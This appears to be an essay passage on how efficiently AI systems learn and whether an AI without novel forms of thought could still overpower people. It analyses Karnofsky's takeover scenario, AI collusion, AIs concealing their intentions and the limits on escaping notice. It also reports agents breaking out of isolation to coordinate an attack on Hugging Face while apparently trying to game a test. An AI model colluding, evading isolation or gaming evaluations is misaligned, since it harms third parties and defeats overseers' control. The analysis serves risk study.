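A simulation with more causes isn't always better, though. Someone has to estimate the effect of each cause, and with little data many of the estimates will be wrong, as may have happened in the Fragile Families Challenge. Sotala points out that superforecasters, some of whom spend only a few hours a day on their forecasts, probably don't consider vastly more factors than other people. He finds this encouraging, because it means a machine might predict much better than we do without enormous simulations. But it also suggests that choosing the right causes matters more than being able to consider many.

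### Where experience doesn't help

Sotala accepts that some fields produce hardly any experts. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions that perform well, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out.

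A field must also contain stable patterns to learn. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that long-term political forecasting has practically none. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each had about an even chance of being born a girl, and nobody could have predicted how the twentieth century would have gone if they had been. Sotala concedes that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for every possibility, and that some rare events would surprise it. But he says the consequences of a surprise may be easier to predict than the surprise itself. Someone who failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 could still have forecast whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

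A machine needs feedback to learn from its mistakes, however clever it is, and Sotala argues that old records can provide it. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then looking, and a machine could do the same with millions of recorded conversations. This should work well for predicting what people usually say, but it works less well for predicting what would have happened if somebody had said something else, because nobody has a record of that.

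Sotala also sees no reason why the limit on learning speed should be at the human level. He cites a long-running American study of talented young people, which compared the top and bottom quarters of the most able 1 per cent. About 32 per cent of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20 per cent of the bottom quarter, and 7.5 per cent had patents, compared with 3.8 per cent. So extra ability still makes a difference at the top of the human range. But the figures don't show that the most able people needed less data, since they may have read more and worked harder.

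### The ideal learner

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses. Suppose the data arrive as a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. The method gives each program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2^(−*n*), so shorter programs count for more, and it discards any program that gets a digit wrong. To predict the next digit, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict 0 and, separately, the weights of those that predict 1.

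We can easily see why this works if the string involves no chance. Suppose the program producing it is *K* bits long, and we always bet on the digit with more weight behind it. Whenever we lose, we discard the weight behind the wrong digit, which is at least half of what remained. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after *K* mistakes at most 2^(−*K*) is left. But the true program alone has that much weight and we never discard it, so no rivals remain and we make no more mistakes. If the true program is 500 bits long, we will make at most 500 mistakes, even if the string goes on forever.

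When chance plays a part, the method can include programs that give probabilities instead of definite predictions. Solomonoff proved that its total expected error then has a similar limit:

the sum, over all *t*, of E[(*M*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(*μ*).

Here *μ* is the process that produces the string, and it must be one that a computer could simulate. The index *t* counts the digits from 1 to infinity. *μ*ₜ is the true probability that digit *t* is a 1, given all the digits before it, and *M*ₜ is the probability that Solomonoff's method gives. E is the average over all the strings the process might have produced. K(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

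If K(*μ*) is 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 over the whole infinite string. On average, the method will therefore be wrong by more than ten percentage points at most about 34,700 times. Each error is the difference between the method's estimate and the true probability. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the estimate will soon be close to 70 per cent, but nobody could use it to remove the remaining uncertainty about how each toss will land.

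No real machine can run Solomonoff's method. It would have to work out what infinitely many programs do, and some of them run forever without producing the next digit. No test can always identify those programs, so the machine couldn't always tell when to give up on one. Even a rough approximation would take too long if it tried the programs one by one. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs exactly 100 bits long, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need 40 billion years to try them all. Real learners therefore have to guess which patterns are worth testing, and one mind can be far better at this than another.

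The bound also covers only the string that the learner receives. If the string comes from a camera pointing at a tree, the method will become very good at predicting pictures of the tree. It may never answer a question about the planets, because a wrong answer wouldn't make those predictions any worse.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 notice stars changing in brightness, one every second. The changes encode about 4.2 million zeros and ones over a month and a half, then stop for ten years. Scientists find that the digits form a grid, and guess that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. In the second grid the objects have moved slightly, and after the third, physicists have to revise their laws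 of motion. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. His story vividly illustrates how much thinking a fast enough mind could do about each picture, but it isn't evidence for his claims, since he could decide what his scientists would discover.

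titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, wrote a detailed reply. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Einstein's equations by accident, so titotal takes the claim to be that the frames would make relativity reasonably *likely*. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker than that, but stronger than saying that a superintelligence could write the equations down.

The frames contain enough data if we only count bits, but titotal points out that most data are useless for any particular question. Three colour images from a cheap webcam hold about 22 million bits before compression. In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a commenter reports that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at only about 500 bits. But a photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on gives us almost no information, however many megapixels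 it has. And once we can see from twenty frames that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little.

Yudkowsky agrees that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, so the disagreement is about whether a falling apple shows any trace of relativity. By a rough calculation, relativity's predictions for an object falling near the ground differ from Newton's by around one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

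Many other theories also fit the frames. titotal suggests that the ground might push or pull everything equally, that objects might naturally accelerate unless something stops them, or that the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The theory that masses attract one another fits the frames only if a mass about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view is hidden off-screen.

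The spaceship is a surprising example, because Einstein started from the same idea. He noticed that someone in a closed cabin can't tell whether it is resting on the ground or accelerating through empty space, since everything inside falls the same way in both cases. A machine that saw two different apples fall together might therefore think of relativity fairly early. This supports the weaker reading of Yudkowsky's claim, which only requires relativity to be on the list, but it gives the machine little reason to pick relativity from that list.

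One possible reply is that the machine could pick Einstein's theory for its simplicity. One commenter argues that Einstein's main equation is very short for a mind that already knows the geometry of curved spaces, and that the fall of an apple fits his theory and Newton's equally well. titotal concedes that relativity may be the simpler theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames of a falling apple wouldn't reveal those facts.

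Another commenter raises what I think is the harder problem. Solomonoff's method weighs the whole program that produces the pixels, not just the law of physics in it. The program also has to specify that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more bits than the law. The shortest program may therefore use a more complicated law that shortens the rest. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass illustrate the danger, because both were computer graphics made by code that contained neither theory of gravity.

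### When somebody has to do an experiment

Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move only about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. No amount of thought about a video could separate the attraction from the breeze. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798 by hanging small ones from a delicate balance near others of about 160 kilograms, in an enclosure that kept out draughts.

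In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. Nobody had a good explanation until Einstein accounted for the shift with general relativity in 1915. Since the crucial evidence was already available, a better reasoner might have found the theory decades earlier without any new observations. This is a good example of what Yudkowsky has in mind, although it relied on long and careful records of a planet rather than three frames of an apple.

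An experiment becomes necessary when the remaining theories fit all the recorded evidence equally well and no naturally occurring case would distinguish them. A better mind would reach this point with fewer theories left and could design a more informative experiment. It would still have to build the apparatus and wait for the result.

### Training and new tasks

How people and machines compare in sample efficiency depends on where we start counting. If we count from the start of training, machines do badly. By Patel's estimates, a leading language model trains on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood. This comparison is somewhat unfair to machines, because it leaves out everything a child sees and hears, and because evolution had already prepared the child's brain. But evolution's contribution has to fit in a genome that holds less than a gigabyte.

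We can also count only the evidence a trained system needs to learn a new task. Prior knowledge then greatly reduces how much it has to learn, as it does when a chess player learns a variant of chess in two minutes. Solomonoff's bound then depends only on the part of the rule that the learner can't already work out from what it knows. A system could therefore learn very inefficiently during training and efficiently afterwards.

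The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed a test of this second kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim, so the player has to discover both by trying things. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

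(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

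ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with another. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed the record when it became too long. Memory therefore accounts for most of the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

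The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models with one another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter seems fairer to me for comparing models with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. In that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

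That baseline is the median among people who completed the level. The foundation originally used the second-best player, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the scores depend too much on luck. So Astra has shown that typical players fall well short of the best possible performance, but not that the best players do. The score also counts only actions, not how much the machine thinks between them. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

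Training can also make a machine look like a faster learner than it is. A company could have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The model would then have little left to learn during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier versions of ARC. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the grid's numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation tried to prevent this in the new test by keeping most of the games secret and making them different from the public ones. Nobody has shown that Astra practised on similar games, but we can't tell from its score how much its training contributed.

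*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery with a different set of games. Its 70 games are short strings of text, so players don't need to interpret pictures. Each has its own hidden rules, for example that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their moves. At least one person beat every game at the first attempt, while the best model tested on the full set, Claude Opus 5, won 50. Testing ended before Astra was released.

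On the levels that both completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, a difference that could easily be chance. Those were probably the easier levels, because Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers told it the rules, without any advice on strategy, it won 69. It could already carry out almost any plan the games required, but it lacked the ability to find the rules. Most of the people who found them were keen puzzle solvers. Some played for more than an hour with pen and paper, and one reported still working on the answers during dinner.

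## Could a mind with no new kind of thought still be dangerous?

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and a force of 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby, and about a year later they held his capital. Nobody supposes that Pizarro had ideas no Inca could have grasped, and he was surely far from the best possible general. He did have steel, horses and guns, and he arrived just after a civil war and probably an epidemic. Within a few years the Incas had learned to trap horsemen in mountain gorges, but by then the Spaniards had reinforcements and thousands of local allies.

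A rival can be dangerous without being a higher kind of mind. It only needs a *relative advantage*, meaning it is better than its opponents at whatever decides the contest.

### Good enough to win

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, by a blogger whom a reader addresses as Kaura, replies to Kelly's argument that reason must be finite. Kaura concedes that no agent could solve every problem, that AI may not improve exponentially, and that nothing can be best at everything. But to be dangerous, an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would only have to beat human defences. Kaura thinks we should worry once there is even a fairly short list of important problems that are trivial for the AI and insurmountable for us.

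An AI that improved steadily or unevenly could still get beyond what people can follow. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares this to a runaway train, which doesn't have to approach the speed of light to escape its operators' control.

Kaura answers Kelly and Hoel's point that generalists lose to specialists by arguing that many of the trade-offs in human brains come from biology, not from thinking. For example, smaller, more tightly packed brain cells might process information better, but ours are already close to the size at which they would start firing at random. Brains also have to do many things unrelated to controlling the world, such as managing our standing in a group. An engineer could leave much of this out. Where two ways of thinking do interfere with each other, a machine might switch between them as the task required, which people can do only to a limited extent.

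Kaura points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. If people had reached the point where improving one mental ability weakens another, we might expect those with good memories to be worse at reasoning. This suggests that most of us are below that point, though the cleverest people may have reached it.

Kaura admits that we don't know which skills give the most power over the world. Kaura also assumes that the AI has already obtained the materials and equipment it needs through "some unspecified general villainy". This is a large assumption, because a clever newcomer with few resources can easily lose to a less clever opponent with many.

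### A hundred units

The *gambler's ruin* problem shows how much resources matter. Two sides have 100 units of money between them. In each contest the loser pays the winner one unit, and they go on until one side has everything. If a side starts with *i* of the *N* units and wins each contest with probability *p*, then, as Sigman (2009) shows in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, its chance of ending up with everything is

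(1 − (*q*/*p*)^*i*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*N*),

where *q* is 1 − *p*, its chance of losing a contest. If the contests are perfectly even, the chance is simply *i*/*N*. With 100 units in all, the formula gives these results:

| Starting units | Wins 50% of contests | Wins 51% | Wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% | 63% |

If one side has a 51 per cent chance of winning each contest, someone who watched a few dozen contests could not tell which side was better. Yet from an equal start, that side achieves total victory 88 per cent of the time, after an average of about 1,900 contests. With a 55 per cent chance in each contest, it fails only about once in 23,000 attempts.

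A side that starts with five units will usually lose despite a one-point edge, because a short run of bad luck wipes it out before the edge has time to matter. It would have to win just over 60 per cent of the contests to have the same 88 per cent chance of winning everything. Small advantages compound, but a newcomer needs either a large advantage or somebody else's resources, and Pizarro had both.

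The size of each bet matters too. In *The Gambler's Ruin* (2022), Norton considers a gambler at an American roulette wheel who wants to turn 50 units into 100 by betting on red. The wheel slightly favours the casino, so if he bets one unit at a time, he has a 99.5 per cent chance of losing everything. If he bets all 50 units at once, the chance is only 52.6 per cent. The weaker side should therefore prefer a single big gamble. By the same reasoning, people might have less to fear from one decisive contest with a slightly superior machine than from thousands of small ones over customers, contracts or computer security.

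The formula assumes that the contests are independent, that the edge never changes, that one side's gain is always the other's loss and that nobody else joins in. Real conflicts break all these assumptions. Suppose the two sides start with 50 units each, and the weaker one learns enough from its opponent to match it after 100 contests. By then the 51 per cent side will have gained only two units on average, so its chance of winning everything is about 52 per cent instead of 88.

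The weaker side might also find allies. If they joined at the start and cut the stronger side's chance of winning each contest from 51 to 49 per cent, its chance of winning everything would fall from 88 to 12 per cent. But if they joined only when the stronger side already held 95 of the 100 units, it would still win everything 82 per cent of the time. The formula can also understate the danger, because a real winner can spend its gains on better equipment and increase its edge.

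### Speed and copies

A machine could have a large advantage without any unusual ideas. If it thought no better than a good engineer but a hundred times faster, and its opponents needed five days to notice a problem, meet and agree what to do, it would have the equivalent of 500 days to prepare for their response. Speed matters most in work that consists of reading, writing and calculating, because the machine doesn't have to wait for anything to be built.

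People also can't copy their experts. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a society has to select from millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce one Go player of world-champion strength. Someone can make a second AlphaZero by copying the program to another computer.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks copying alone could make AI dangerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do everything a remote worker can, and nothing more. He assumes that somebody develops it in about 2036, and that training it takes vastly more computing than running it. Based on estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, its developer could use the amount of computing used for training to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces,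 including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

These numbers depend on running costs, which may be higher than Karnofsky assumed. Current systems often reason at length before they act, and GPT-6 Astra cost far more per game than the human players on ARC-AGI-3. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing as his estimate implies, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a post about his argument, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it requires so many copies. That seems right, since several million skilled workers who never sleep would still be more than any company employs.

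Copies also share weaknesses, so a defender who found a flaw in one of Karnofsky's workers might have found it in all of them. The trick that let an amateur beat KataGo, for example, would have worked against every copy of the same version, whereas a trick that fools one human player may not fool another.

### Acting together

A hundred million workers are a threat only if they cooperate. Kaura points out that human cooperation is slow and wasteful because we have to put our thoughts into vague words and each of us spends years learning much the same things as everyone else. Programs might share what they learn more directly.

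AI systems can already cooperate when nobody wants them to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated test scored them, so the attack is little evidence of whether AI systems would try to seize power. But it does show that they can do harm using only kinds of thinking that a human hacker would understand.

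One reader of Kaura's essay suggests that cooperation among AIs would make us safer, because AIs that shared ideas would progress faster than secretive ones, so any AI that tried to take over the world would face a larger and more capable alliance. Kaura replies that each member would cooperate only until it saw a chance to exploit the others. The reader asks for proof and says that groups that reward honesty and punish cheating can outcompete groups of cheats.

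The threat of punishment can deter cheats that expect to deal with the same partners again. It doesn't deter a cheat that could take everything in one move, because nobody would be left to punish it. The alliance would therefore protect its members only while no member or faction could do that.

Having many AIs might not protect people. If their goals differed from ours in random ways, the differences might roughly cancel out. But if the usual training methods pushed all of them in the same wrong direction, adding more AIs wouldn't help. Karnofsky similarly thinks that a balance of power between companies or governments, each with its own AI, wouldn't help if the AIs on every side were willing to cooperate against people. But nobody has shown that they would be. The agents that METR studied all belonged to one company and had similar tasks, which gave them more reason to cooperate than the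 systems of rival countries would have.

### Can people keep up by using AI?

Pizarro's opponents had no horses or guns at first, but people facing a hostile AI would have their own AI. Companies sell access to their best systems, and competitors often match a new ability within months. The defenders would also start with nearly all the world's factories, land, money and weapons. If their AI gave them even odds in every contest, a challenger that started with 5 out of 100 units of resources would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning overall. If it gave them better than even odds, the challenger's chance would be smaller still.

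Barak and Edelman imagine people using AI as an adviser, and Hoel thinks specialised programs would beat a general one. Kaura objects that defenders relying on specialised tools would have to know what the hostile AI was planning before they could choose the right ones, and that somebody would have to combine the results, which people do slowly. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2018 adding a person to a Go program no longer improved its play.

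Go is a misleading example in one respect, because a Go player can't refuse to play or change the rules. But a government can disconnect a system, freeze a bank account or require two people to approve a payment. People can therefore limit what a machine is able to do, even if they contribute nothing to its choices within those limits.

The defenders could also use general AIs as capable as the hostile one, working at full speed. Human slowness would then matter much less, but the defence would depend on those AIs remaining loyal, which they don't in Karnofsky's scenario. People could instead use weaker systems they had more reason to trust, but would lose some of the speed and skill they needed. The argument that people can keep up is therefore strongest when the threat is one rogue system, or criminals with a stolen one, and weakest if the best systems on every side have the same fault.

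### Waiting for the physical world

Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, four for thinking and six for building and testing. A machine that did all the thinking in a second would still need six years. Thinking even faster would save almost no time, though the machine might need fewer tests if it designed better ones. Kaura accepts that materials could be the main limit on a young AI, because the physical world moves slowly.

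Its rivals would have to wait for tests too, so it would still finish four years ahead of a human team that began at the same time. But other people would have many chances to notice during those six years. People would have to supply the materials, put up the buildings and connect the electricity, and any of them might ask questions or refuse. Plans that need only software are more worrying in this respect because they have fewer such steps.

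Energy could also limit the number of copies. In the preprint *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, which was not peer reviewed, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argued that the chips of the time used far too much energy for a superintelligence, which would have to outmatch a large population, not just one brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 300 million of them use about six gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. If a machine needed a thousand times as much power as a brain to do the same work, 300 million copies would need more electricity than the whole world generates. If it needed ten times as much, they would need less than many countries use. The argument therefore depends on the estimate of this ratio, which changes as engineers improve chips and programs.

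Data may also limit intelligence. *Limits to Learning* argues that this limit is fundamental, whether intelligence runs on neurons or silicon. It draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes our species' success mostly to knowledge people pass on to one another rather than to individual cleverness. If this is right, an AI that had learned everything in our records would need new evidence, and could collect it only as fast as the world produced it.

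But Henrich's account also gives us a reason to worry. If people came to dominate other animals by sharing what they learned, then machines that shared everything they learned, instantly and without mistakes, would have a stronger form of the same advantage. They would also start with all the knowledge people have written down, which is more than any person could read. The data limit might keep them from knowing vastly more than humanity as a whole, but they could still know more than any general or minister they had to outwit.

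### Who opens the door

Institutions also slow things down. In most places a machine can't legally own a factory, and a person who wants to build one needs permits, loans, insurance and staff. These requirements could delay a hostile AI for years if people knew it was hostile.

Both Kaura and Karnofsky expect people to give AI power willingly. Kaura thinks we want help with difficult problems so badly that we would give an AI data, equipment and eventually control, as long as it seemed to share our values. Karnofsky expects businesses to install AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly including in robots and weapons. The AIs could behave well while their numbers and influence grew. On this account, they wouldn't have to build up their power from a small start, because people would have given them most of it.

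Karnofsky agrees that the obvious response, switching off the computers, would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some way to protect themselves, perhaps with the help of people they had deceived, threatened or won over with promises. The details are speculative, as he says, but many people have helped an outside power against their neighbours, including the allies who marched with Pizarro.

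Opponents also adapt, which makes most long plans fail. An AI could adjust its plan at every step, as engineers do when they steer a chaotic system, so it wouldn't have to foresee each reaction. But a plan that took years would give the people opposing it many chances to discover it. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice each week, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of doing so for two years.

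### Failures people already know how to study

If Jennings is right that the danger is familiar failures at greater scale and speed, there is some reason for hope. Banks have long had to deal with employees who cheat on their targets, hide losses or conspire with one another, so they separate duties, keep records that the employees can't change and bring in outside auditors. People could apply the same methods to machines without having to understand a higher kind of thought.

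After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of such cases, The Decoder reported. Investigators would ask whether the AI had tried to deceive people, whether several copies had worked together, and whether particular parts of its training had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

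The agents, by contrast, had acted over a few days. Learning from accidents works for aircraft because, after a crash, investigators can still find the cause and engineers can correct it before too many more crashes happen. It would work for AI under the same conditions, which held in July, when the agents left a long record of their messages and reasoning that people could read.

Karnofsky thinks they might not always hold. He expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but compares the situation to a revolution, where rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then move quickly when they see a chance to win together. If so, we could learn very little from a long quiet period. But the comparison assumes that AIs could hide their intentions for years. The July agents' messages don't suggest that those systems could have, though a more careful system might not leave such a record.

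### What each side would have to show

Karnofsky deliberately leaves out why AIs would attack us. He thinks that if people are about to create something capable of defeating all of humanity, they should ask why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. That is a sensible rule for deciding how careful to be, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is. Someone who predicts disaster also has to show that the AIs' goals would conflict with ours and that many of them would act on those goals together.

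They would also have to show that the machines' advantage extends to the activities that bring power, such as winning allies and controlling supplies, and that it would last. A machine that writes code a hundred times faster than people has a lasting advantage over unaided people, but perhaps none over a company that uses the same machine. They would also need a believable account of how the machines would turn a small share of the world's resources into a large one before anyone stopped them. In Karnofsky's account, people would hand over the resources for profit, which is easier to believe than most explanations.

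People who think the danger is manageable would have to show that the need for experiments, energy and permission would slow harmful plans as much as useful ones, and that defenders would get equally good AI in time and be able to trust it. If they rely on learning from accidents, they also need a reason to expect the early ones to be small. Proving that intelligence has a maximum, or that humans can understand anything a machine can, would not show that the danger is manageable.

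Researchers could measure some of this by recording how long defenders take to match a new ability after somebody first uses it against them, and how many contests take place in the meantime. If an edge of one percentage point needs 1,900 contests to do its damage, that would take about eleven weeks with hourly attempts to break into computer systems, but nineteen centuries with one new weapon a year.
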